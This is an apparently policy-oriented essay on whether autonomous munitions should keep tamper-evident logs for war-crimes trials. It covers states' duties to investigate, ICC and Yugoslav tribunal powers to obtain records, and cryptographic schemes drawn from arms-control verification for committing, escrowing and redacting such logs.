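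Watermarks are more dependable when a detector finds one, but their absence proves little. If a fifth of fake war images came from Google's products and SynthID recognised nine in ten of those, it would miss 82% of all the fakes. Forgers can also remove watermarks. According to Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, published attacks by moderately equipped adversaries reduce detection to below 50% for three leading families of image watermark. Signing images at capture avoids some of these problems, but a screenshot of a signed picture does not carry the signature.

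To use a detector on the minibus video, a court would need to know the detector's error rates on footage from that type of munition. Detectors built for faces or phone clips may never have been trained or tested on such footage. The court should treat a detector's result as a reason to investigate further, and ask for the original file and the device, as the MH17 investigators did with the camera from Torez.

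Tools that detect fake images don't work on a log made of numbers. A forger could generate those numbers with a simulator. PX4's developers provide one that runs the real flight software on an ordinary computer and writes logs in the usual format. An army with a similar simulator could produce a log of a simulated minibus mission with the approval moved to a time that suited it. An expert might notice that the simulated sensor data lacked the vibration of a real engine, but the army could copy that vibration from a genuine flight.

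## Must a state keep these logs and hand them over?

States must investigate suspected war crimes, but no treaty expressly requires an autonomous weapon to keep a log, so a state may have none to disclose. If a log exists, an international court usually needs the state's cooperation to get it.

### The duty to investigate

The 1949 Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations of the conventions, and to bring them to court. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires states to make their commanders report breaches. In a 2005 study of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that every state must investigate alleged war crimes by its own forces.

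In 2019, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, published non-binding guidelines on investigating possible violations of the laws of war. The guidelines advise armed forces to record their operations, secure evidence at the scene and report incidents up the chain of command. The state then decides whether an incident calls for a criminal investigation or an administrative one, which might deal with faulty procedures. A criminal investigation should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt.

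Most of these duties begin after something has gone wrong. Once the army in the minibus case learned that civilians had died, it would have to preserve the munition's log. But if the designers had not made the munition save its detections, the army could investigate promptly and honestly and still not learn what the software had identified. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a duty to conduct effective investigations implies a duty to create the records they will need, but states have not generally accepted this argument.

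Such records can also protect the accused. In September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had hijacked near Kunduz, and the bombs killed many civilians. German prosecutors closed the case against him because they concluded that he had believed only insurgents were there. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found their investigation adequate. The court noted that infrared video from the jets and recordings of the radio traffic supported the colonel's account.

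### What the United Nations talks have produced

The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) drafted its proposals in a "rolling text" that the chair revised between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025 states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" when an incident may have broken the law, and says they should also provide understandable controls, written guidance and training. The text does not mention logs, records or traceability, and an internal mechanism leaves the investigation to the state whose forces are under suspicion.

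Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in a January meeting noticed that previously agreed language on traceability had disappeared. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called for its return in *Box IV* (2026). But even the coalition did not ask for logs when it commented on the accountability section. It welcomed the passage on controls, guidance and training, and argued that accountability depends on meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

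The chair circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and put it into the draft report of 7 July, according to a transcript of the final session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The draft again included traceability. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 39(c) as imposing "requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" on how the weapons operate.

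Requiring traceability is less strict than requiring a log. An army might call a munition traceable because engineers can follow its detection program back to the training data and test results. But investigators need a record of the flight to trace a particular strike back to a particular approval. The ICRC connects the paragraph to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, so it is mainly concerned with whether commanders can foresee and limit a weapon's effects, not whether a court can reconstruct them later.

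Some governments objected even to this. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records, in its transcript for 3 September, that the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed legal language, and said the new draft clarified them. The chair had also cut paragraph 46 to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' "internal matters". From that description, paragraph 46 appears to be the provision on internal investigations.

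The group adopted its report the next day. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But at the November conference in Geneva, the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate for a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference instead told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference works by consensus.

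Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. If Russia is right, existing law requires an army to investigate the minibus strike but does not clearly require it to have recorded the strike.

The same convention already requires records for other weapons. Its amended mines protocol of 1996 requires the parties to a conflict to record where they lay mines, keep the records, and share them with the other side and the United Nations after the fighting ends. A 2003 protocol requires them, as far as practicable, to record and retain information about the explosive munitions they use. These records are meant for clearing the ground, not for prosecutions. But they are a useful precedent for the next round of drafting, because states have already accepted that using some weapons creates a duty to keep records.

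### National rules and the EU's AI Act

The 2023 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and controls that operators can understand. It also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. It does not expressly require a weapon to log each attack, and it sets no period for keeping such logs. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could change this.

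Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive makes named senior people responsible for AI systems and requires teams to document and manage the risks throughout a system's life. That paperwork is mainly meant to show that a system is safe and lawful to use. In the minibus case, a court could learn from it that the army knew its detection program confused buses with trucks, but not what the program displayed to the operator on the day.

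The European Union's AI Act is much more specific about logs. It will require "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, to record events automatically. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, the log must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

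But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI systems used in lethal force. Public international law has no equivalent rule on logs, so the law will require better records from a program that sorts job applications than from one that selects a vehicle to attack. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would also be too short for war crimes. Investigators may not reach the site of a strike in that time, and the ICC has no time limit for prosecuting war crimes.

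### "No way of knowing"

If no rule requires an army to keep records, it may not even be able to tell whether it used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The American military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

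Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that the technology officer had described.

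Airwars takes this to mean that the military cannot tell whether particular strikes relied on AI. The spokesperson was referring only to one strike and one list. Even so, the second answer weakens the first. An investigator who could not match the strike to the list would have struggled to rule out AI, and finding no sign of AI is weak evidence of its absence if nobody had recorded its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

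Labelling AI's contribution appears feasible. The American agency that runs part of Project Maven, the military's program for finding targets in images, created a standard notice for intelligence products generated by AI. If such a notice had stayed attached to the target through every later database and approval, the spokesperson could have answered the question by looking up the strike. Investigators could use the label to identify which system's records to request, though not to determine whether the AI was right.

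### The Blaškić decision

An international court still has to obtain the log from the state that holds it. The leading decision comes from the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In January 1997, the tribunal issued a subpoena, an order backed by a threat of punishment, for documents held by Croatia and its defence minister. Croatia replied that the tribunal had no power to subpoena a sovereign state.

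The appeal judges ruled in October 1997 that the tribunal could issue binding orders to states, because the Security Council had created it and obliged every member of the United Nations to cooperate. If a state refused, the judges could report it to the Council. But the tribunal could not subpoena a state, because it had no means of punishing one, or subpoena officials over their official work.

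Croatia had also argued that it could withhold documents to protect its national security. Wells cites the decision as recognising a principle similar to the state secrets privilege in national law. The principle is weaker than many national versions, because the judges refused to let a state decide alone whether to withhold documents. Instead, they offered protections such as closed hearings, redacted documents and inspection by a single judge.

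An order also had to identify specific documents, explain why they were relevant and avoid overburdening the state. The first condition is hard to meet if the prosecutor does not know what a weapon records. In the minibus case, a request for "all data about the strike" might be too broad, and a request for "the detection log" might name a file that does not exist. A public rule on what every munition must record would let the prosecutor ask for a named file from a particular munition on a particular day.

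Withholding documents can also hurt the accused. In 2000, the trial judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years. After the death of Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, the new government opened archives that had been closed to the tribunal. Blaškić's lawyers used newly available documents in his appeal, and in 2004 the appeal judges overturned most of his convictions and cut the sentence to nine years.

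### What the ICC can demand

The ICC depends on a treaty, so it has less power over states than the Yugoslav tribunal had. Its member states must provide official records when it properly asks for them. Under Article 93(4) of the Rome Statute, a member may refuse to produce documents or disclose evidence only on grounds of national security, and it must follow the procedure in Article 72.

That procedure begins with negotiation between the state and the court, which might narrow the request, find another source, or agree on a summary or a closed hearing. In the minibus case, the army might agree to supply the approvals and the operator's screen images but withhold the munition's radio frequencies. If the talks fail, the state must give specific reasons for refusing, unless giving them would reveal the secret.

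If the judges decide that the log is relevant and necessary to establish guilt or innocence, they can ask for more consultations. They can also find that the state has broken its obligations and refer the matter under Article 87(7) to the Assembly of States Parties, the body of member governments that oversees the court. If the Security Council sent the case to the court, the referral goes to the Council instead.

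A referral may achieve very little. Prosecutors spent years asking Kenya for bank, telephone and other records in their case against its president, Uhuru Kenyatta. They withdrew the charges in December 2014 for lack of evidence. The judges found that Kenya had failed to cooperate and referred it to the Assembly in September 2016, when there was no longer a trial in which the records could be used.

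Article 72 also lets the judges infer that a fact did or did not exist when a state withholds evidence. This would be a strong remedy if the state were on trial, but the ICC tries individuals. If the army hid the minibus log, inferring that the operator had recognised a bus would be unfair to the operator, who hid nothing and might want the log disclosed. Judges could more fairly infer something in the operator's favour, such as that an order to abort might have existed, but the army could then help its own soldier by withholding the log. An inference against a commander would be fairer if there were evidence that the commander had helped to conceal the log.

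States that have not joined the ICC have no general duty to help it. They include the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Turkey and Iran, several of which make or use advanced drones. The ICC can try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory, so it could issue a warrant for a weapon's operator, but it could not order the operator's army to hand over the log. Article 87(5) of the Rome Statute lets the court invite a non-member to help under a special agreement. The Security Council can impose a duty to cooperate, as it did on Sudan and Libya, but any of its five permanent members can veto that.

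States' willingness to share evidence voluntarily changes with politics. Wells notes that President Biden ordered the US government in 2023 to share evidence of Russian war crimes with the court, but the Trump administration moved in 2025 to unwind American efforts to investigate those crimes. According to Wells, NATO governments in the 1990s withheld evidence against the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević while they thought he might help make peace, and supplied it once they decided he was an obstacle.

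### Secret evidence and the rights of the defence

States are more willing to share secret material if they can control its use. Under Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute, the ICC prosecutor can agree to keep material confidential and use it only to generate new evidence. For instance, an ally of the army might let the prosecutor watch its aerial video of the minibus strike. The prosecutor could use the video to find a witness in a nearby house, but could not show it in court without the ally's consent.

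Rule 70 of the Yugoslav tribunal worked similarly. If the provider agreed to let its material be used at trial, the judges could not order it to produce more, and its witness could cite confidentiality and decline to answer questions. The United States supplied its aerial images of Srebrenica on these terms. The judges could still exclude the evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighed its value.

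These promises can conflict with the prosecutor's duties to the accused. Article 54(1) requires the prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. Article 67(2) requires the prosecutor to disclose any evidence they hold or control that they believe tends to show innocence, reduce guilt or cast doubt on the prosecution's evidence. If the ally's video showed the munition turning towards the minibus before any approval, the operator's lawyers would badly need it.

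The conflict nearly ended the ICC's first trial. In the case against Thomas Lubanga, the prosecutor had collected more than 200 documents, mostly from the United Nations, under confidentiality agreements. Some might have helped the defence, but the prosecutor could not show them even to the judges. In June 2008 the judges halted the case because they could not guarantee a fair trial. It resumed after the providers agreed to let the judges examine the documents, and the trial opened in January 2009. Prosecutors who accept a secret log should therefore insist from the start that the judges may see it.

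A prosecutor also cannot disclose records that the army has not handed over. Wells writes that disclosure duties generally cover only material in the prosecution's possession. But in many civil law countries, prosecutors must look for exonerating evidence, so arguably they must request it from government agencies that are cooperating with them. American prosecutors sometimes have to search other agencies' files too. At the ICC, the accused can ask the judges to seek a state's cooperation, but the state can raise the same security objections.

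Defence lawyers may also rely on equality of arms, the principle that neither side should be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. An army that helps the prosecution could use AI to search millions of hours of drone video, while the defence might have two or three lawyers and a part-time expert. Wells expects more such arguments but doubts they will succeed, because courts have not been receptive and usually defer to governments on national security.

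That deference would be risky for a weapon's log. A judge may be able to tell whether a paragraph of an intelligence report matters to the defence, but it can be harder to tell whether a single number does. If the army blacked out the confidence scores to hide how its software works, it might also hide when the software's confidence that a target was a truck fell from 0.91 to 0.52. A defence expert with security clearance should see the full log before anyone decides which entries are irrelevant.

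### Collecting more and sharing less

Wells argues that new technology will increase what armies collect and make them less willing to share it with courts. The first claim is hard to dispute, since drones were reportedly finding 86% of Ukraine's targets by mid-2023 and can film places that no investigator could reach during the fighting. AI also lets armies search material that would otherwise go unread. Much of what American forces collected in Afghanistan after 2001 has never been translated.

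States have an incentive to keep their data secret. Wars increasingly depend on data, and an enemy that learns what an army knows can move its own troops or attack the source of the information. AI adds another reason for secrecy. If nobody can fully explain how a system reaches its conclusions, officials can't be sure that a particular piece of data is unimportant to it, so they may want to protect everything, including material they would once have released.

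Rivalry between major powers makes this worse. In 2017, when the Security Council urged states to share battlefield information about foreign terrorist fighters, the main concern was Islamic State, which had no intelligence service comparable to Russia's or China's. Governments also wanted the fighters in prison, so trials served their security policy. Wells thinks they may see less benefit in trials when the main threat is another state.

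Governments also have reasons to disclose information. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Britain published intelligence about Russian preparations, partly to undermine any pretext Russia might invent. France released its drone video from Gossi to rebut an accusation. But Wells points out that a government willing to publish information for strategic reasons may still refuse to give it to a court. A press office can release 30 seconds of video without answering questions, but a court may ask for the recording of the whole flight and an expert to explain it.

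Wells supports this forecast with examples rather than figures on how often states share records, and the forecast mostly concerns evidence of an enemy's crimes. The incentive to withhold records is even clearer when an army's own weapon killed the civilians, since disclosure could reveal its methods and lead to its soldiers' conviction. Courts should expect the military records they receive to disproportionately favor the governments that hold them.

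### British flights near Gaza

From December 2023, British surveillance aircraft flew from Cyprus over the eastern Mediterranean, including over Israel and Gaza. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, counted more than 500 flights by March 2025. The government said the aircraft were unarmed, had no combat role and were only looking for hostages held by Hamas, and that it gave the Israeli authorities only information about hostages. It also said it would consider a formal request from the ICC for information relevant to war crimes.

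Campaigners and some members of parliament wanted to know what else the cameras had recorded. The question became more urgent after 1 April 2024, when Israeli drones killed seven workers from the aid group World Central Kitchen, three of them British. According to press reports, a British aircraft had flown near Gaza that day, and the defence ministry refused to release its footage, citing security.

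Britain may hold footage of air strikes even if the government's account of the mission is accurate. An aircraft looking for hostages can film a strike, and a rule about what Britain passed to Israel does not limit what Britain stored. The footage may also show nothing useful, because the aircraft could have been elsewhere or had its camera pointed at another district. The flight path and camera logs could show whether the camera was pointed at a strike, without anyone publishing the video.

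As an ICC member, Britain would have to comply with a proper request from the court or justify a refusal under Articles 93(4) and 72, so "consider" understates its obligation. If the request covered material that Israel had given Britain in confidence, Britain would have to ask for Israel's consent under Article 73, and Israel, as a non-member, could refuse. Footage from Britain's own aircraft does not need Israel's consent unless the two governments agreed otherwise.

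The Israeli military's own records were harder to obtain. Australia, one of whose citizens died in the same attack, sent a retired air chief marshal, Mark Binskin, to examine Israel's inquiry. Israel showed him drone video of what the operators had been looking at, but not the audio, which might have revealed what they thought they saw and who told them to fire. A court that accepted only the video would lack that information too.

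### The military case against mandatory logs

Secrecy is the most serious military objection to handing over logs. A collection of logs could reveal how far away a munition detects a vehicle, what score it needs before it attacks and how it behaves under jamming. An enemy could use this to build better decoys, and even a single log released for a trial might help.

Secrecy is a good reason not to publish logs, but a weaker reason not to keep them. The state could store a log under its own classification and disclose it only under the protections in Article 72. Secrets also become less sensitive over time. By the time of a trial, the army may have replaced the detection program several times, and a judge could take that into account. An army might also be able to prove some facts about a log without disclosing it.

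Armies also worry that enemy soldiers may recover an intact munition and read its log. Public-key encryption largely prevents this. The munition carries a public key, which can encrypt records but not decrypt them, and the matching secret key stays at home, so the soldiers could not read entries already encrypted. They might still extract the detection program, which the munition needs in a usable form to fly its mission, but that risk exists whether or not the munition keeps a log.

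The cost depends on what the rule requires. At 500 bytes each, the 60,000 records in the minibus log would total 30 megabytes. Ten minutes of video at 5 megabits a second would add 375 megabytes. Ten thousand such flights would need about 4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Software to sort the records and staff to answer requests would cost more than the storage, but armies can adapt systems they already have. Wells reports that Ukraine added a layer to Delta, its battlefield information system, to catalogue damaged cultural sites.

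The main expense is getting the records off the weapon. A recorder that survives an explosion could cost more than a small drone made from commercial parts, and sending the data continuously by radio could reveal the drone's position. Armies fighting for survival would probably ignore a rule that required black boxes on every cheap drone. Requiring the ground station to keep whatever it sends and receives would cost much less. Those records would not show what a fully autonomous munition did after losing its link, so the rule could require more of weapons that may attack without a link.

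Without a log, operators have to rely on memory and their commanders' goodwill to defend their decisions. A log might shift the blame from an operator to a hurried procedure. Some officers may still fear, understandably, that complete logs will make operators hesitate or encourage lawyers to judge a half-second decision with years of hindsight.

A state could also object that it would keep honest records while its enemies kept none. The same problem arose with the mines protocol, which some armies have ignored. Careful armies still map their minefields because their own soldiers may have to cross them. They have a similar reason to log autonomous weapons, since an army that cannot find out why its munition attacked a minibus has to worry that the next one might attack its own trucks.

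## Who could hold the proof when the state is the suspect?

In the minibus case, the army owns the munition, issues its keys and stores its log, which it may have good reason to falsify. Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country that wants to check whether a rival is obeying a treaty may have to put sensors on the rival's territory, where the rival can tamper with them.

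### Sensors on a rival's territory

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, developed much of the theory. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) recalls a plan that the United States considered in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet side needed signed messages that it could check but the Americans could not forge.

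The country that hosts the sensor, meanwhile, worries that the sensor might send out secrets along with the agreed measurement, so it wants to read every message before it leaves. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the message is a 48-bit number. The sensor adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host has a different key that can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so it can confirm that a message contains only the agreed number and then pass it on. The monitoring country decrypts the message and checks for the 16 zeros. If the host invents a message, it has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing those zeros.

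With a single shared key, one side would have to trust the other. The host could forge messages if it had the key in advance, and would have to let each message out unread if it received the key only afterwards. Simmons also discovered that signatures can carry hidden messages, so the host needs to approve the signing method too.

This protects the two countries from each other, but an outsider might still suspect the monitoring country of forging evidence, because that country knows the sensor's secret key. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) solves this by combining authentication from two or more parties. Each party has to trust only the part it supplied, and nobody can forge a message undetected unless all of them collude. A third party, such as a court, can then rely on the data.

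A munition could use the same idea by carrying the army's signing chip and a second chip from an outside body. A court would accept only log summaries that both chips had signed. The outside body's chip would have no radio, so its signatures could leave only through the army's computer.

The 1988 paper assumes that cheating can occur only when the data is handled. In the minibus case, the army could leave both chips alone and feed them a false video. It could also tamper with the second chip while inspecting it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that a host needs close access to monitoring equipment, perhaps with no inspector present, to check that it is safe and leaks no secrets, and that this is a prime opportunity to tamper. The outside body could reduce the risk by supplying 20 identical chips, letting the army choose 10 to take apart, and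 installing the rest itself.

### How treaty monitors protect their data

The largest working example is the network that monitors the nuclear test ban. The network operates even though the treaty is not yet in force. It is designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, according to *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009). The stations detect vibrations, sound waves and radioactive material, and digitally sign their data at the source.

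The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods because many governments need to check the monitoring data without being able to fake it. A signature also stops the sender from later denying that it sent the data, as Mukhortova notes in a conference poster. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos, another Sandia researcher, advised also authenticating the commands sent to stations. On a munition, this would cover approvals, abort orders and changes to the settings.

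The host countries still have a lot of control. In Russia, the defence ministry runs the stations. The CTBTO announcement *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes an April 2026 course in which station operators nominated by governments learned to generate keys and install certificates. The network can tolerate this control because several stations, usually in different countries, detect most events of interest. A state that falsified its own station's data would still have to explain the data from the others. A strike on a minibus, however, is much too small for such a network to detect.

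The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies more on protecting each device. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and says its newer model has three layers of cryptographic protection inside a case that shows whether someone has tampered with it. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) says that sensors in a similar family should sign all data at the source, number every message, and destroy their secret keys if they detect tampering. A munition could do all three, provided that a rough launch did not set off the tamper detector.

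### Commit now, reveal later

An army is unlikely to send foreigners a live log of its attacks, but it might send them hashes. For each flight, it would generate a long random number s and lodge

c = H(s ‖ log)

with an outside witness. If a court later orders disclosure, the army produces the log and s, and the court recomputes c. A match proves that this exact log existed when the witness received c. Until then, the random number protects the log against guessing, as it would for the mission files in the Valdai case. With periodic summaries, the army can do this during the flight instead of waiting for the log to be complete.

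The army could still cheat by submitting two logs, one in which the operator approves the strike and one in which the munition acts alone, and later revealing whichever suits it. To prevent this, the witness could require the army to register its munitions in advance and give each one a numbered place in a hash tree. With 10,000 munitions, the army would send the witness one root every second, with random values in the places of munitions not in flight. Place 1,234 could then hold only one value at a given second, and 14 hashes would be enough to prove that value.

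This also limits what the scheme leaks. An enemy could learn nothing useful from the hash itself, but could infer from a burst of hashes at 4 a.m. that an attack had begun. If the army sends one root every second, in war and peace, the traffic looks the same however many munitions are in the air. The roots take up about 1 gigabyte a year, not counting signatures. The register would still reveal roughly how many munitions the army has, unless it also listed fictitious ones.

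Iran's nuclear monitoring shows the risk of letting the suspect keep the recordings. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* describes a February 2021 deal under which IAEA equipment would keep recording but Iran would withhold the data until it received sanctions relief. The Iran Primer reports that hardline lawmakers wanted the footage deleted when the deal expired that May. Iran extended the deal for a month instead. In June, after a reported attack on a workshop that made centrifuge parts, Iran removed four of the cameras. When inspectors saw them in September, one had been destroyed and its data storage was missing.

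In June 2022, Iran removed all the surveillance equipment connected with the 2015 nuclear deal. According to IAEA (2025), the agency lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and some other items, and cannot recover that knowledge. Inspectors could have used hashes sent abroad to detect a substituted recording, but not to recover a missing one.

An encrypted copy held abroad would solve that problem if the state did not have the only key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders. Say the key is 7. The army picks a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three holders its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can work out the line and find the key, but one alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 at any value. Real systems use enormous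 numbers and slightly different arithmetic, and they replace the line with a curve if three or more holders must agree.

Armies would be reluctant to accept this, since enough holders could together open the log without a court order. An army could also deposit an encrypted file of gibberish. The holders could catch this by occasionally opening the logs of randomly chosen training flights.

### If the state lodges nothing

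On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site released radiation. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) reports that five Russian test-ban monitoring stations then went offline. Russia first blamed a communications fault, then said that sharing the data was voluntary. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, pointed out that these were the stations most likely to detect the radioactive plume, and said that "making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification."

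An army's hashes could be useful in the same way. If they had arrived every second for three years and stopped an hour before the minibus strike, the gap would justify an investigation. It would not be enough for a conviction, because jamming or a broken server might have caused it.

If the army lodges hashes but refuses to reveal the log, the court still knows that the army made a commitment for that munition at that time. A judge could then reject any summary of the log that the army offered in its own favour. As with other withheld evidence, though, the judge should not hold the refusal against the operator.

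The IAEA similarly distinguishes between missing information and a finding that a state broke the rules. IAEA (2026) records a January letter in which the agency warned Iran that it could not reach a conclusion about the affected nuclear sites and material without declarations and access.

### Proofs over redacted records

Even an army that obeys a court order will want to black out some of the log, but removing a single character makes an ordinary signature fail. A redactable signature avoids this problem by hashing each field of a record separately, combining the hashes in a tree and signing the root. To hide a field, the army replaces it with its hash, so the court can still compute the root and check the signature.

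For example, record 59,400 might contain the time, the operator's account, the command and the radio frequency. The army could hide the frequency and show the other three, but it could not deny that the hidden field existed, because its hash would remain. Each field needs its own random number added before hashing. Otherwise, someone could work out a hidden confidence score with two decimal places by trying all 101 possible values.

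Arms control researchers have worked on the same problem. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes a device called the Red Box, which signs data from treaty-monitoring sensors. The device is meant to let the host review and, if necessary, redact the data, while the monitoring side can still trust that what remains is authentic.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The army could use one to prove that none of the hidden commands was an order to abort. In one common method, the army's software turns the statement into a long series of calculations and commits to every intermediate result. The court's software then checks randomly chosen parts of an encoded version, in which even one false step would almost certainly show up. This is practical for a few thousand log entries. Proving that a detection program output "truck"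 for a particular video is much harder, because the proof takes far more computing than running the program.

These proofs cover only the specific claims being checked. The army could truthfully prove that the log contained no abort order even if the log contained a message reading "hold, checking for civilians". This is another reason to let a defence expert with security clearance see the whole log first.

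### Who should hold the hashes?

An ally is the easiest choice for the army to hold the records, since the two may already share secure communications. But an ally may have supplied the munition or helped choose the target, and would then share the army's interest in hiding a mistake. A neutral state has less reason to lie, but it may still depend on the army's government for trade or protection, and the army might accuse it of bias if the case went badly.

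An international body would have more credibility with a court. The ICC is a poor choice because many military powers reject it and hackers have broken into its systems. The Red Cross is neutral and has access to most wars, but it depends on confidentiality, and under the ICC's rules it cannot be forced to disclose information or testify. A small technical body might be more acceptable. The test-ban organisation collects and distributes data but, as Coxhead and Jepsen explain, leaves it to governments to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. A body that only stored hashes and confirmed when it received them would have a similarly limited job.

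A public blockchain removes the need to choose a holder, but it is too slow to be enough alone. Bitcoin adds a block about every 10 minutes, so the whole minibus flight could take place between two blocks. The ledger might then not show whether the army committed to its log before or after the strike. White and colleagues also note that a blockchain preserves the order of events but does not guarantee their exact time.

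Several witnesses acting jointly seem the best option. There might be five of them: an ally, two neutral states, a technical body and a university. A hash would count only if enough of them had signed it. If there are n witnesses and q must sign, any two groups of q have at least

2q − n

members in common. With three signatures out of five, the overlap is one, so the army could get two conflicting hashes accepted by corrupting a single witness. With four out of five, it would have to corrupt three. The stricter rule has a cost, because the system would stop working if two witnesses were offline.

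### Black boxes for robots, aircraft and cars

In 2017, the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", a recorder that continuously stores the robot's sensor data and decisions. They modelled it on the flight data recorder and wanted investigators to use it to find out why a robot had caused an accident.

Aircraft recorders are designed to survive fire and impact, and international rules determine who investigates an accident. The investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, so crews and airlines accept the recorders more easily. Soldiers would have more to fear from a recorder meant for war crimes trials.

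Aviation rules can also leave the evidence with a suspect state. On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Under international rules, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, so Iran kept the recorders. French experts did not read them until July, six months after Iran admitted responsibility.

Car recorders are much simpler and typically save a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data around a crash. United Nations rules for cars with automated lane-keeping are more relevant to the minibus case, because they require a separate record of when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. A weapon could keep an equally small record of who was in control. The record would need no video, so an army could disclose it with little risk.

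White and colleagues divide responsibility for a robot's log among four roles. The custodian, such as the manufacturer, preserves the log, and the owner has a stake in its accuracy. An independent reporter records events, and an auditor investigates them. This division works for a taxi company that distrusts the maker of its cars. In the minibus case, the army would be both owner and custodian, and would probably control the reporter too.

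In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Each autonomous system would be registered to a legal person, such as a defence ministry, and its record would name an accountable officer. The limits on a mission would be written as rules that an onboard device checks before each act. A chain of records would store the version of the rules in force, the device's verdict and a hash of the input. For some attacks, the architecture could require separate approval from several officers.

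Blycha and colleagues' proposal would help a prosecutor find the people behind a strike, including whoever approved the mission's limits. It would be less useful for checking the army's honesty, because each state would register its own systems. Full black box recording is optional. In the paper's example, a search-and-rescue drone that loses its link checks the rules on board and sends its records when it reconnects. A loitering munition may explode before it can reconnect. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

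### What each measure stops

The table assumes that the army uses four measures together, since each covers gaps in the others.

| Adversary | Army key sealed in the munition | Hashes lodged during the flight | Second chip from an outsider | Encrypted copy abroad, with a split key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy captor | Stops forgery unless the captor extracts the key | Exposes changes to the earlier flight | Forces the captor to extract two keys | Preserves the original for comparison |
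| Operator | Stops the operator from signing a false munition log | Exposes later edits | Adds little | Survives deletion of the army's copy |
| Commander | Fails if the commander can order a new key | Exposes a replacement log | Stops a replacement without the outsider's signature | Survives an order to destroy the log |
| State | Fails, because the state issues the key | Exposes later edits, but not false data from the start | Stops a log invented on a laptop, but not false sensor data | Stops the state from withholding what it deposited |
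| Manufacturer | Fails if the manufacturer kept a copy of the key | Exposes later edits, but not faulty software | Stops a replacement log, but not faulty software | Lets an expert look for the fault |
| Court insider | Exposes an edited file | Exposes an edited file | Exposes an edited file | Supplies a clean copy |

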